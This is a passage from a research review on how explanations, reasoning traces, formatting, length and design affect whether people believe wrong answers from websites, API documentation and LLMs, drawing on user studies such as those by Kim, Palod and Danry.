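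Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that irrelevant neuroscience has a mild effect on how people judge explanations. It affects how satisfying they find an explanation more than how convincing they find it. This difference matters here because readers can find an explanation satisfying without acting on it.

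The neuroscience results help with the theories' disagreement over technical padding. The padding raised ratings among people who knew little about the subject. Oppenheimer's long synonyms lowered ratings, perhaps because they made whole passages laborious to read, whereas Eriksson and Weisberg's team left the rest of the text readable. The wrong answer about Requests could likewise seem more credible with a single remark that the library passes each call to a lower-level package, urllib3. The remark is true and sounds like a reason, but it doesn't settle whether `requests.get` retries.

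The evidence that decorative charts persuade people is weaker. Tal and Wansink reported in 2014 that trivial graphs and formulas made advertisements more persuasive and increased belief that a product worked. FORRT's *Blinded with science* lists one replication attempt, by Dragicevic and Jansen in 2018, which failed.

Ordinary photographs make people believe a claim more than brain scans or charts do. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment by Newman and colleagues in which people judged trivia statements, such as one about the botanical family of macadamia nuts. People called a statement true more often when a photograph of its subject appeared beside it, even though the photograph gave no evidence about whether the statement was true. Other researchers have replicated this several times. Michael and colleagues suggest that photographs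 have more effect because a familiar picture helps people connect a claim to what they already know, whereas a brain scan may mean no more to a layperson than an ink blot. If so, an unfamiliar architecture diagram in a technical answer should do little to make a beginner believe the answer.

### Official addresses and leaving the page

A web address can be good evidence of who runs a site. In the United States, for example, only government bodies can register a .gov address. But anyone can register a .org address, and many people still see it as a sign of a reputable institution.

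The Stanford studies did not test web addresses separately, but they included the site of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. All eight health experts ranked it first. Consumers ranked it third, behind the Mayo Clinic and InteliHealth. Many of the consumers who reviewed it did not mention its reputation, so an official identity evidently helps only with readers who recognise what it stands for. One consumer thought the site looked boring and counted that in its favour, because a scientific site should look boring.

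Readers can also give an official appearance too much credit. *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2019) describes how ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated live websites. Official-looking logos and domain names often misled the historians and the students, who tended to stay on a site and study it. The fact-checkers glanced at the site, then opened new tabs to find out what other sources said about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They reached better-founded conclusions in a fraction of the time.

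One task shows why leaving a site helps. It paired the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, with the American College of Pediatricians, a far smaller group that had broken away from it. Both have .org addresses and sites that look like those of respectable medical associations, but a reader who searches for their names soon learns about the split. The historians were expert readers, so their difficulty suggests that careful reading can't make up for evidence that isn't on the page.

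### When every answer has the same design

The students in Wobbrock's second study could partly separate reliable outlets from unreliable ones because each outlet had its own design. Much of that information would have been lost if the researchers had put all 200 articles in one template. Chatbot users are always in that position, because a chatbot presents all its answers in the same typeface, colours and spacing. An attractive interface may make them trust the product more, but it can't help them pick out the wrong answers.

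The Stanford percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much design affects which AI answer people believe. The participants also had two sites to compare, which makes differences in appearance easy to see. The neuroscience effect is likewise larger when the same people see material with and without the irrelevant addition. A developer who asks one question normally gets one answer, so these effects may be smaller at work than in experiments that let people compare.

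Answers that share a template can still differ in length, technical wording, equations and code. Among these features, the studies of scientific-looking text give the best evidence that irrelevant technical wording has an effect, mainly on people who don't know the subject. Experienced programmers may also be affected, because people often ask an LLM about the libraries they know least.

Reputation is less useful for judging AI answers. The health experts could use it to rank one site above another, but a model's right and wrong answers come under the same company's name. Lateral reading has to change for the same reason. Fact-checkers leave a website to find out who runs it, but knowing who runs a chatbot would not settle whether `requests.get` retries. The developer has to look up the claim itself in the library's manual or source code. If the answer links to a page, the developer can check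 who runs that page.

Developers can test an answer that contains code, which few of the Stanford participants did with the sites they judged. Those participants tested most often with search engines, where a test took seconds. Running the line with `max_retries` is about as quick, but the sentence "retries are built in" is harder to test because the developer would first have to make a connection fail.

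## Studies of how developers use API documentation

Unlike the consumers in the Stanford study, who judged websites they had no further use for, developers usually open API documentation because they have code to finish, and what they take from it ends up in a program. Researchers have watched developers use documentation, logged the pages they opened, varied the design of the pages and inspected the resulting code. None of these studies involved AI answers, but they describe the habits developers formed using human-written pages.

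### Watching developers at work

Developers do not reliably report how much they use documentation. Meng, Steinhardt and Schubert (2019) recount an older study in which software engineers said they spent about 40% of their time on documentation, but only 3% of the events that observers logged involved it. Meng and colleagues therefore recorded the screens and eye movements of 11 developers in Germany as they worked with an unfamiliar API. The API belonged to a commercial service that online shops use to order shipping labels and parcel pickups. In each of five tasks, the developer had to build a request with the right address, parameters and values.

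On average, the developers spent 49% of the session in the documentation. They spent 18% of the session on the reference pages, which list each part of the API with its parameters, and 21% on two sets of pages with code examples. They spent only 8% on pages about the underlying concepts, and several developers hardly opened them. The 49% may be higher than in ordinary work, since the API was new to everyone and people may read more when they know someone is watching.

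Eight of the 11 developers fitted one of two working styles from earlier research. Four were opportunistic. They started coding almost at once, looked things up only when they needed them and seemed willing to risk mistakes. One changed parameter values to ones that had worked for similar problems, without checking that this API accepted them. Another typed parameters from memory and didn't check the spelling. Opportunistic developers also built each solution on the code from the previous task, so mistakes could carry over.

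The four systematic developers explored before starting the tasks, and two of them sent the service a trial request and studied the response. The systematic developers started each task with a fresh example from the documentation, adapted it using the reference pages and read the relevant passages more closely.

An opportunistic developer is therefore more likely to leave a wrong code example unchecked. But both groups began with an example that someone else had written, and the systematic developers checked only their own changes against the documentation. They had no reason to doubt the documentation, because it contained a correct solution to every task. If one of the examples had been wrong, a systematic developer might have noticed that it contradicted the reference page, while an opportunistic one would probably have found out only if the request failed.

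The more experienced developers were not more careful. All four opportunistic developers had programmed for at least ten years, and none of the four systematic ones had programmed for more than ten, though with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. Neither style was clearly faster. The quick developers were those who worked in online retail and could guess, for example, that a special parameter marks a parcel as a return. That guess was right, and guesses like it often are, which helps explain why experienced people can skip checking without running into problems. The `max_retries` parameter in the retry answer is the kind of name such a person would guess.

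Meng and colleagues advise documentation writers to repeat important information in code comments, because opportunistic developers tend to skip the text and go straight to the code. The false claim in the retry answer is in a code comment, "Retries are automatic".

Better-organised documentation helps developers when it is correct. In a later experiment, Meng and colleagues (2020) gave one group of developers documentation that followed published design guidelines and another group a version that did not. The first group made fewer errors and worked faster. Developers with similar experience have some reason to prefer well-organised pages, though not necessarily to believe them more.

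### Logs from a hundred thousand readers

Nam, Macvean and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Documentation Usage via Page-view Log Analysis*, studied far more people in much less detail. They used page views from the month of May 2020 by over 100,000 users of the documentation for four cloud services, two that process language and two that manage streams of events and logs. The team added up how long each user spent on each of 11 types of page, then used a program to group users with similar totals.

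The program sorted users into 320 groups. Users in one group averaged more than two hours over the month on a few how-to guides and read almost nothing else. Those in another opened many types of page but spent less than half an hour in total. These patterns somewhat resemble the task-driven and exploratory reading that Meng and colleagues saw, although page views can't show whether someone was working opportunistically or systematically. What people read also correlated with their experience of the product and with whether they went on to use the API.

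More than 80% of the documentation's users made no recorded requests to the API in the following three months. Some may have used it through a shared company account, which the logs would not connect to them, but many were probably just looking around. If those readers had come across a false statement, they would not have discovered the error by writing code that failed.

The logs are also weak evidence of how much developers check. A page can stay open while nobody is reading it, and Nam and colleagues dropped visits shorter than 30 seconds because they expected many of them to be accidental clicks. An earlier study by Brandt and colleagues, which they cite, found that developers took tens of seconds when they only wanted to remind themselves of a detail. The filter may therefore have removed many visits in which someone just looked up a parameter's name.

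### Design, length and relevance

*The Effect of Visual Design and Information Content on Readers’ Assessments* (Watson, 2015) reports an online experiment that varied the visual design of API reference pages and the kinds of information in them. Each developer did four tasks. In each task, they read a question from a typical programming situation, looked at a reference page and decided whether it was relevant to the question. Watson measured how quickly and accurately they decided, and asked how credible and professional the page seemed. The analysis covered 698 tasks by 201 developers in 30 countries.

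Changes to the design had no significant effect on the time developers took to judge a page, but affected how credible and professional it seemed. Changes to the information affected all three. *How do design, length, and relevance affect how people use API reference* (Johnson, 2015) summarises an interview in which Watson gave more detail. Developers took about 44 seconds to judge a page, whether or not it was relevant. They judged shorter pages more quickly, but rated longer pages as more credible and professional. The interview also recommends a strong visual design for documentation that has to win credibility for a product, which implies that such a design raised the ratings.

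This is the most direct evidence that the look of technical documentation affects professional readers' opinions of it. It extends the website findings to people who had a technical question to answer. The design changed their ratings without detectably changing how fast they worked.

Watson tested how developers judge relevance, not whether they detect false content. The page on `requests.get` is relevant to a question about retries whether or not what it says about them is true, so a developer could correctly call it relevant after 44 seconds without checking any of its claims. The experiment therefore can't show that better design leads developers to accept more errors. A statistically significant difference also isn't necessarily large, because several hundred tasks are enough to detect fairly modest ones.

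Longer pages seemed more credible even though they took more work to assess, which favours the rule of thumb "length implies strength" over fluency theory as an explanation. But a longer reference page normally contains more information too, and a reader may reasonably think better of a page that covers a function fully.

Even relevance is hard to judge without some knowledge of the subject. In *The Role of Conceptual Knowledge in API Usability*, Ko and Riche (2011) asked seven students, all of whom had worked on large software systems, whether certain Bluetooth and wifi features were possible on two mobile phone platforms. Most of the students knew little about these technologies. They had 20 minutes for each question and could use anything on the internet.

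Students who knew the subject recognised the right page and could describe the code they would write. The others often couldn't tell whether they had found what they needed. One reported finding "maybe the right page but I didn't get it". Another saw someone online mention doing something similar and concluded that the feature was possible. Six of the seven looked up terms on Wikipedia or similar sites, but this rarely helped.

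The students were also reluctant to read cluttered or inconsistent sites and mostly read those that looked easy at first glance. Appearance can affect what people believe by influencing which pages they read.

### What developers complain about

When asked about problems with documentation, developers complain more about its content than its presentation. *How API Documentation Fails* (Uddin and Robillard, 2015) reports a two-round survey of 323 software professionals at IBM. In the first round, 69 people gave examples of good and bad documentation, and the paper sorts the bad ones into ten faults. The most common were missing information (20 examples), ambiguity (16), long-windedness (12) and code examples without enough explanation (10). Only six examples concerned outdated information, and four concerned incorrect information.

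In the second round, another 254 people reported how often they had come across each fault in the past three months and how much trouble it had caused. They rarely encountered incorrect information, but judged it a severe problem when they did. Six of the ten faults, all of them faults of content, had made at least one person give up on an API and choose another.

Some errors in human-written documentation are much like an LLM's. One respondent complained that the documentation for a scheduling feature said a parameter accepted the full format of a standard Unix timetable file, when the API handled only part of it. The documentation also listed a field that wasn't available. Another respondent had trouble with HBase, a database system, because `getServers()` returned a collection of servers in one version and a number in a later one. Someone reading the documentation for the wrong version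 would find the right method name and no sign that the return type was different.

A survey can count only the errors that people noticed. A developer who believed a false sentence and never ran into trouble had nothing to report, so wrong information may be more common than these answers suggest. It would also tend to look severe, because people remember the errors that broke something.

The complaints about long-windedness can be consistent with Watson's finding that longer pages are more credible. A developer may find a long page tiresome to search and still assume from its length that the writer knew the subject.

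Much official documentation contains little useful information. In *Patterns of Knowledge in API Reference Documentation*, Maalej and Robillard (2013) had 17 trained people classify 5,574 randomly chosen entries from the reference documentation of the Java and .NET platforms. Among the entries for individual functions and other members of a class, 43.3% for Java and 51.0% for .NET contained information of little or no value. Each platform presents its entries in a uniform format, so readers can't tell from the layout which ones are worth reading. With pages like these, it is sensible for developers to skim the prose and go straight to the code.

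### Code that works but isn't secure

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) compared the code people write using different sources of information. They gave 54 Android programmers, most of them students, an unfinished app and four tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. One group could use only the official Android documentation, and another only Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions and vote on the answers. A third group had two books, and a fourth could use whatever they liked.

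Each task had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked, and the team had checked that every source contained a secure one. The instructions did not tell participants to think about security. In one task, the app had to connect to a server whose certificate, the digital document that proves the server's identity, had the wrong name. One quick solution was to make the app accept any certificate. This removed the error message and let the app connect, but it also allowed an attacker to impersonate the server.

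The last two columns of this table combine the published percentages:

| Source allowed | Tasks with working code | Working code that was secure | All tasks: working and secure | All tasks: working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 51% | 34% | 33% |
| Official documentation | 40% | 86% | 34% | 6% |
| Books | 66% | 73% | 48% | 18% |

Participants with Stack Overflow finished many more tasks than those with the official documentation, but they produced no more code that was both working and secure. The official documentation may not have protected people from mistakes, since some who never got their code to work might have chosen an insecure solution if they had had more time. Participants with books did best at producing code that was both working and secure, but hardly anyone with a free choice of resources opened a book.

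Participants who could use any source visited the official documentation most, but as the time limit approached, they often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow. Of their working solutions, 66% were secure, which was not significantly different from the Stack Overflow group's share.

Participants were more likely to rate the official documentation and the books as correct than Stack Overflow, so greater trust in Stack Overflow does not explain why they pasted these snippets. Yet nearly everyone who had to use the documentation or the books said they would have done better with other sources. One participant said "I know this is a very bad idea" and then used the snippet, relying on it without trusting it. A questionnaire about trust would not have detected this. Other participants were probably unaware of the danger. In 79% of the tasks, participants never mentioned security while thinking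 aloud, and only four people included "secure" or "security" in a search.

The 14 professional programmers in the study got an average of 2.8 of the four tasks to work, compared with 2.1 for the other participants. Their working code was only slightly more likely to be secure (69% against 66%).

The experiment can't isolate the effect of presentation because it compared whole sources of information. The official pages had fewer examples to paste than Stack Overflow, but they also differed in content, length and organisation. Participants who used the official documentation or books missed ready-made code most. Some could explain the secure solution correctly but didn't know how to write it. Participants who used Stack Overflow sometimes found code they didn't understand. One said while scrolling through snippets, "I do not understand this, and nobody explains it."

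Acar and colleagues also examined the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants had opened. Of these, 41 were relevant to the tasks and 20 contained code that someone could paste. In ten of the 20, all the code was insecure, and only three of those ten discussed the danger. Seven others had only secure code, and the remaining three had both kinds. The abstract of the original report, *You Get Where You're Looking for*, gives the share of threads with secure code as 17%, which corresponds to the seven with only secure code out of the 41 relevant threads.

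Votes gave readers some help. Threads that discussed security had a median of 16 votes, compared with 3 for the rest. Threads with secure code also had more votes than threads with insecure code, but with so few threads the difference could be chance. But Help Net Security's *Secure coding in Java* describes research at Virginia Tech that found the most popular answers sometimes contained insecure advice, while correct ones got less attention because their authors had lower reputation scores on the site. Search engines may add to the problem. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure code from Stack Overflow reaches the top of Google's results and that people click on it more often than on secure code.

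Such code also gets into real products. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) analysed 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of them. Of those apps, 97.9% contained at least one insecure snippet. Most of them presumably worked as their developers wanted, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the fault.

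### Which habits carry over to AI answers

An AI answer to a programming question often looks like a good documentation page, with a direct statement, an explanation and an example. Developers are likely to read it the same way, starting with the code. Some of the habits they developed with documentation will be less effective at protecting them from errors in AI answers.

Starting from an example was reasonable when somebody had probably run the code before publishing it, but a chatbot may not have run its example. The systematic developers compared examples with the reference page, which still works if they open the library's own documentation. Comparing the code in an AI answer with the explanation above it is a much weaker check, because the same model wrote both and may have made the same mistake in each, as it did in the retry answer.

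Developers have also learned to expect documentation to be incomplete or unclear more often than false. They can notice a gap or a vague sentence without knowing the right answer, and then look elsewhere. If a manual doesn't mention retries, for example, the reader knows that the question is still open. An LLM that lacks the information may instead write "retries are built in", and a reader who doesn't know the answer can't see that this is wrong.

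Judging relevance is less useful for AI answers, for a similar reason. Watson's participants had to work out whether a page dealt with their question, and Ko and Riche's students spent much of their time on pages that might not. An AI answer nearly always deals with the question because the model writes it in reply. A developer who is used to searching may feel that they have done the hard part once they find a relevant answer, although relevance is little evidence that the answer is true.

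Running the code remains a good habit, since it exposes invented or misspelled parameters. It would not expose code that accepts any certificate.

Time pressure may matter more with AI answers than it did with Stack Overflow. Acar's free-choice participants usually read some official documentation before pasting a snippet. A chatbot supplies the snippet first, so a hurried developer may never open the documentation. Chatbot users also lose the votes and comments that other programmers sometimes used on Stack Overflow to warn about a bad answer.

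## Experiments on explanations, reasoning traces and answer length

LLMs usually add an explanation to their answers, like the retry answer's sentence about three automatic attempts, and some also show the reasoning that came before the answer. Several research teams have tested whether this extra text leads people to accept wrong answers. Few of them used programming questions, but their experiments had an advantage over the studies of web pages and documentation because the researchers knew which answers were wrong and recorded how people responded to them.

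### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional LLM called Theta. Some answers had no supporting material, and others came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. Every participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each of these four formats.

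| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 7, averaged over the versions with and without sources. They therefore made people more likely to accept answers but hardly any better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Sources helped people tell them apart, raising acceptance of right answers by 4 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 8.

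The links led to real pages that mostly contained accurate information, so anyone who opened one had a good chance of finding an error in the answer. People opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers with links. When the answer was wrong, those who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The people who clicked may already have been more careful.

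Participants couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. When answers had no sources, they rated the justification 5.52 on a seven-point scale if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% wrote one, but only 28% did when the wrong answer had an explanation.

The acceptance rates in the table are high largely because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Many participants probably leaned towards the wrong answer before Theta gave it, which would explain why they accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones. The differences between versions are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

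Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. However, 19 participants wrote that contradictions had made them disagree with Theta. Looking for contradictions wouldn't help with the retry answer, which is wrong but doesn't contradict itself.

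### Reasoning traces and arguments for and against

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that some models produce before their answer, and many products show users the trace or a summary of it. It reads like someone working through the problem, so it could make a wrong answer more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

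The team assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, the model that had produced it
- the answer with a summary of the trace, in under 250 words
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which a second model argued within 250 words that the answer was correct
- the answer with arguments for and against it, in up to 250 words for each side

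| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

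Other figures in the paper allow a check on the wrong-answer column. Because half the answers were right, the overall acceptance rate is the average of the rates for right and wrong answers, so:

**wrong answers accepted = 2 × all answers accepted − right answers accepted**

The paper's separate figures for right answers (its "recall") differ slightly from those in the table. With them, the formula gives 54%, 53%, 52%, 57% and 47%, in the same order, and the pattern is unchanged.

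In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large as for people who saw arguments for and against. People who saw the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone, although Palod and colleagues say only arguments for and against did both. These figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive without being informative, and that only arguments for and against help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

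Palod and colleagues also state that traces and explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But that share, shown in the last column, was highest when people saw the answer alone. They attribute this exception to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. When false trust is measured instead as the share of wrong answers that people accepted, only the one-sided explanation increased it, by 4 points.

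Even these differences are uncertain, because about 25 people judged four wrong answers each, so every percentage in the wrong-answer column is based on about 100 judgements. The difference between two such percentages has a standard error of about 7 points, and probably more because each person made several of the judgements. The 4-point rise with one-sided explanations and the 7-point fall with arguments for and against could easily be chance. The wider gaps between right and wrong answers are also uncertain, since a difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 10 points.

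The best-supported result is that people accepted more right answers when they saw a trace (up 15 points) or a one-sided explanation (up 14 points). Both increases are slightly more than two standard errors. The paper's main text calls the rise in false trust significant but reports no significance tests.

Participants also said whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the traces. The model that wrote the explanations had played no part in producing the answers, so participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to where the answers came from. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they didn't. Their judgements were more accurate when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7% against 55.8%), which suggests that an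 unconvincing trace was a better reason to reject an answer than a convincing one was to accept it.

Arguments for and against an answer may still be worth testing on more people, because the case against a wrong answer might identify the actual mistake. In one example from the paper, the AI has evaluated an integral correctly, and the case against its answer consists mostly of possible slips, such as a sign error. But for the retry answer, the case against might have included the fact that `requests.get` has no `max_retries` parameter. Any benefit would then come from additional content that a reader could check, not from the two-sided layout.

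The experiment provides only weak evidence about people who already know the answer, because few participants said they knew it immediately. These participants judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 61.5% with arguments for and against. Counterarguments may unsettle people who are right, but the difference may also be chance. The team asked these participants for their own answers first, but the paper does not report how many then made a harmful switch. In another study, *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) noted that some participants who felt confident about a topic dismissed or overlooked the explanations.

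### Length

An explanation's length alone could account for part of its effect. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), *What large language models know and what people think they know*, in which people overestimated an LLM's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations also made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. This fits the rule of thumb "length implies strength" and Watson's finding that developers rated longer reference pages as more credible.

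Kim and colleagues saw something similar in a preliminary study, in which 16 people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each. The participants then returned to the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as a request for a step-by-step explanation. Their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in 8, but they changed their final answer in only 3. Some said they were more confident because they had received more information or because ChatGPT had repeated its answer. The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from spending longer on the question.

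Longer text doesn't always lead people to accept more wrong answers, however. In Palod's experiment, the one-sided explanations and the summaries had about the same word limit, but people accepted 58% of wrong answers with the explanations and 51% with the summaries. They accepted the fewest wrong answers with the arguments for and against, which could be twice as long as either. These differences may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that length matters more than content. Testing the effect of length alone would require a version padded with uninformative text.

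*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) compared several styles of explanation with 99 participants and found no significant differences in rated trust, competence or usefulness. Most ratings were high whatever the style, which left little room for differences to appear. Some participants said a response was more trustworthy without an explanation, and others said it was less trustworthy.

### Written reasoning and highlighting

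Highlighting adds no sentences to an answer, so it is closer to pure presentation than an explanation is. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared it with written reasoning in *AI Knows Best?*. Their participants, 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people, judged whether tutors' messages to students counted as effective praise, meaning praise for effort rather than inborn ability. GPT-4 gave a verdict on each message and was right 80% of the time. Depending on the condition, participants also saw GPT-4's reasoning, highlighting on the parts of the message it considered good praise, or both. Everyone also judged one set of messages without any AI.

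| Shown to participants | Tutors' errors when the AI was wrong | Lay people's errors when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Verdict alone | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict, reasoning and highlighting | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Written reasoning raised over-reliance (p = 0.004) and reduced under-reliance (p = 0.004). Highlighting had no detectable effect on over-reliance (p = 0.48). Averaged over both groups, people followed about 6 percentage points more of the wrong verdicts and 3 points more of the right ones when they saw reasoning. Reasoning therefore made people more likely to accept verdicts, whether right or wrong, as explanations did in Kim's experiment. It did not significantly change their overall accuracy.

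The first row shows that people working alone made the same mistake on more than half of the messages that GPT-4 got wrong, so much of this measured over-reliance had nothing to do with the AI. Seeing the verdict without any reasoning added 14 points for tutors and 22 for lay people, which is more than the reasoning then added.

Participants probably did look at the highlighting, since tutors took about 11 seconds per message with it and about 6 seconds with the verdict alone. They took slightly longer with highlighting than with written reasoning. The highlights marked evidence in the message under review, whereas bold type in a chatbot's answer usually marks the chatbot's own claim, such as "No, retries are built in", and may affect readers differently. Judging praise is also more a matter of opinion than judging a fact about a software library.

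### Explanations of false claims

When an AI gives a wrong verdict with an explanation, the verdict, the explanation or both could mislead people. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, using news headlines rather than technical claims. Each of the 589 participants first rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then told them whether each headline was true, and they could revise their rating. One group saw only the verdict, such as "This is true", and the other also saw GPT-3's explanation for it. Some verdicts were wrong, and the researchers call the explanations for those verdicts "deceptive".

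Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points. Adding explanations raised it by another 0.32 points, less than half the effect of the verdicts. For true headlines, wrong verdicts lowered belief, and explanations lowered it further.

The added effect depended partly on whether the explanation was logically valid. Danry and colleagues call an explanation invalid if the verdict would not follow from it even if everything in it were true. Readers believed false headlines 0.35 points less with invalid explanations than with valid ones, a difference about as large as the average effect of adding an explanation. For true headlines, validity made no detectable difference. At least some readers were therefore judging the argument, not just reacting to the presence of one. Judging the logic helps less with technical answers, because a false claim about a library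 can still validly support the conclusion. For example, the false claim that `requests.get` retries three times by default would, if true, make the developer's loop unnecessary.

The paper's title makes the stronger claim that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones. The analysis behind this claim measured how far people's beliefs moved rather than how often, and was not preregistered. People's initial ratings could explain some of the result. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one.

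Participants who said they knew more about a headline's topic were more likely to believe false headlines that came with explanations. However, they rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, so a convincing false explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable. Knowledge may therefore still offer some protection.

An earlier version, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also describes 610 people who rated trivia statements, which are closer to technical facts than headlines are, but its main results concern only the headlines. One of the printed trivia examples is wrong. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

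### Headings, bullet points, bold type and code blocks

None of these experiments tested the features that make AI answers look tidy, such as paragraph breaks and lists. Kim and colleagues removed them by telling ChatGPT to write a single paragraph of no more than 180 words, because its first responses to their questions had varied in length and in their use of paragraphs and lists. Danry and colleagues list presentation format among the things they barely explored.

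There may be no published experiment that changes only the headings, bullet points, bold type or code blocks of an AI answer and measures how many wrong answers people accept. Such an experiment would most directly test whether a tidy layout misleads people, so its apparent absence is the largest gap in the evidence.

The most relevant observation comes from *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a study of people using two LLM assistants for help with software. The researchers report that 14 of 16 participants assumed one assistant, SoftAIBot, was correct simply because its response was well formatted. One explained, "I liked the way it gave these steps." Another participant, who was using ChatGPT, kept trusting it after it invented a menu option called Zigzag. But both assistants wrote fluent, coherent English, and no participant saw a plain version of the same instructions.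 Participants may have found the steps convincing because they were specific, not because of their formatting, and comments about layout have the same weakness here as in the Stanford study of websites.

Evidence from real conversations suggests otherwise. Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, asked American adults to look up topics such as vaccines and highway repairs with ChatGPT, and analysed 747 of the conversations. An average reply contained about 22 headings, list items and bold phrases. The number of these elements had no detectable relationship with people's ratings of the replies' quality or the AI's credibility. The estimated effect rounds to 0.00 per element, so 14 more elements, a typical difference between conversations, would change a rating by less than 0.1 points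 out of 7.

That result doesn't rule out an effect of formatting on belief. Most of the replies were heavily formatted, so the study mainly compared heavy formatting with even heavier formatting. It also measured opinions, which can differ from beliefs. People gave lower quality ratings to replies with more complex language, but had more favourable attitudes on the issue after reading them.

Other experiments have changed layout together with other features. *When AI Persuades* (2026) includes visual emphasis, such as bold text, tables and emoji, among several features of misleading explanations. In *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy gave 31 graduate students chatbot replies in standard, lengthy, unstructured and ambiguous styles. An unstructured reply may be harder to understand as well as less tidy, and 31 people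 are too few to reveal a small effect.

An experimenter can change an answer's appearance without changing its words. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) displayed the same text as either an AI answer or a traditional Google search snippet, although this also changed where the text seemed to come from. In the retry answer, an experimenter could remove only the bold type and the shading around the code. Bullet points are harder to isolate, because turning a list into a paragraph usually means adding words to connect the items.

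The main practical obstacle is recruiting enough participants. Suppose people accept about half of the wrong answers in plain text, and formatting raises that share by 5 percentage points. An experimenter would need about 1,600 judgements of wrong answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person judged four wrong answers, that would require about 400 people per version, compared with 25 in Palod's experiment.

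## Experiments on citations, stated confidence and institutional backing

Citations, stated confidence and institutional backing are easier to isolate than most features of an AI answer. An experimenter can add a numbered link, begin the answer with "I'm not sure, but" or put a hospital's name above it without changing its technical claims. Unlike bold type, these features also imply something about reliability. A citation implies that another source agrees, stated confidence implies how likely the answer is to be right, and institutional backing implies that a responsible body stands behind it. Readers have good reason to rely on these features when what they imply is true.

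### Seeing a citation and checking it

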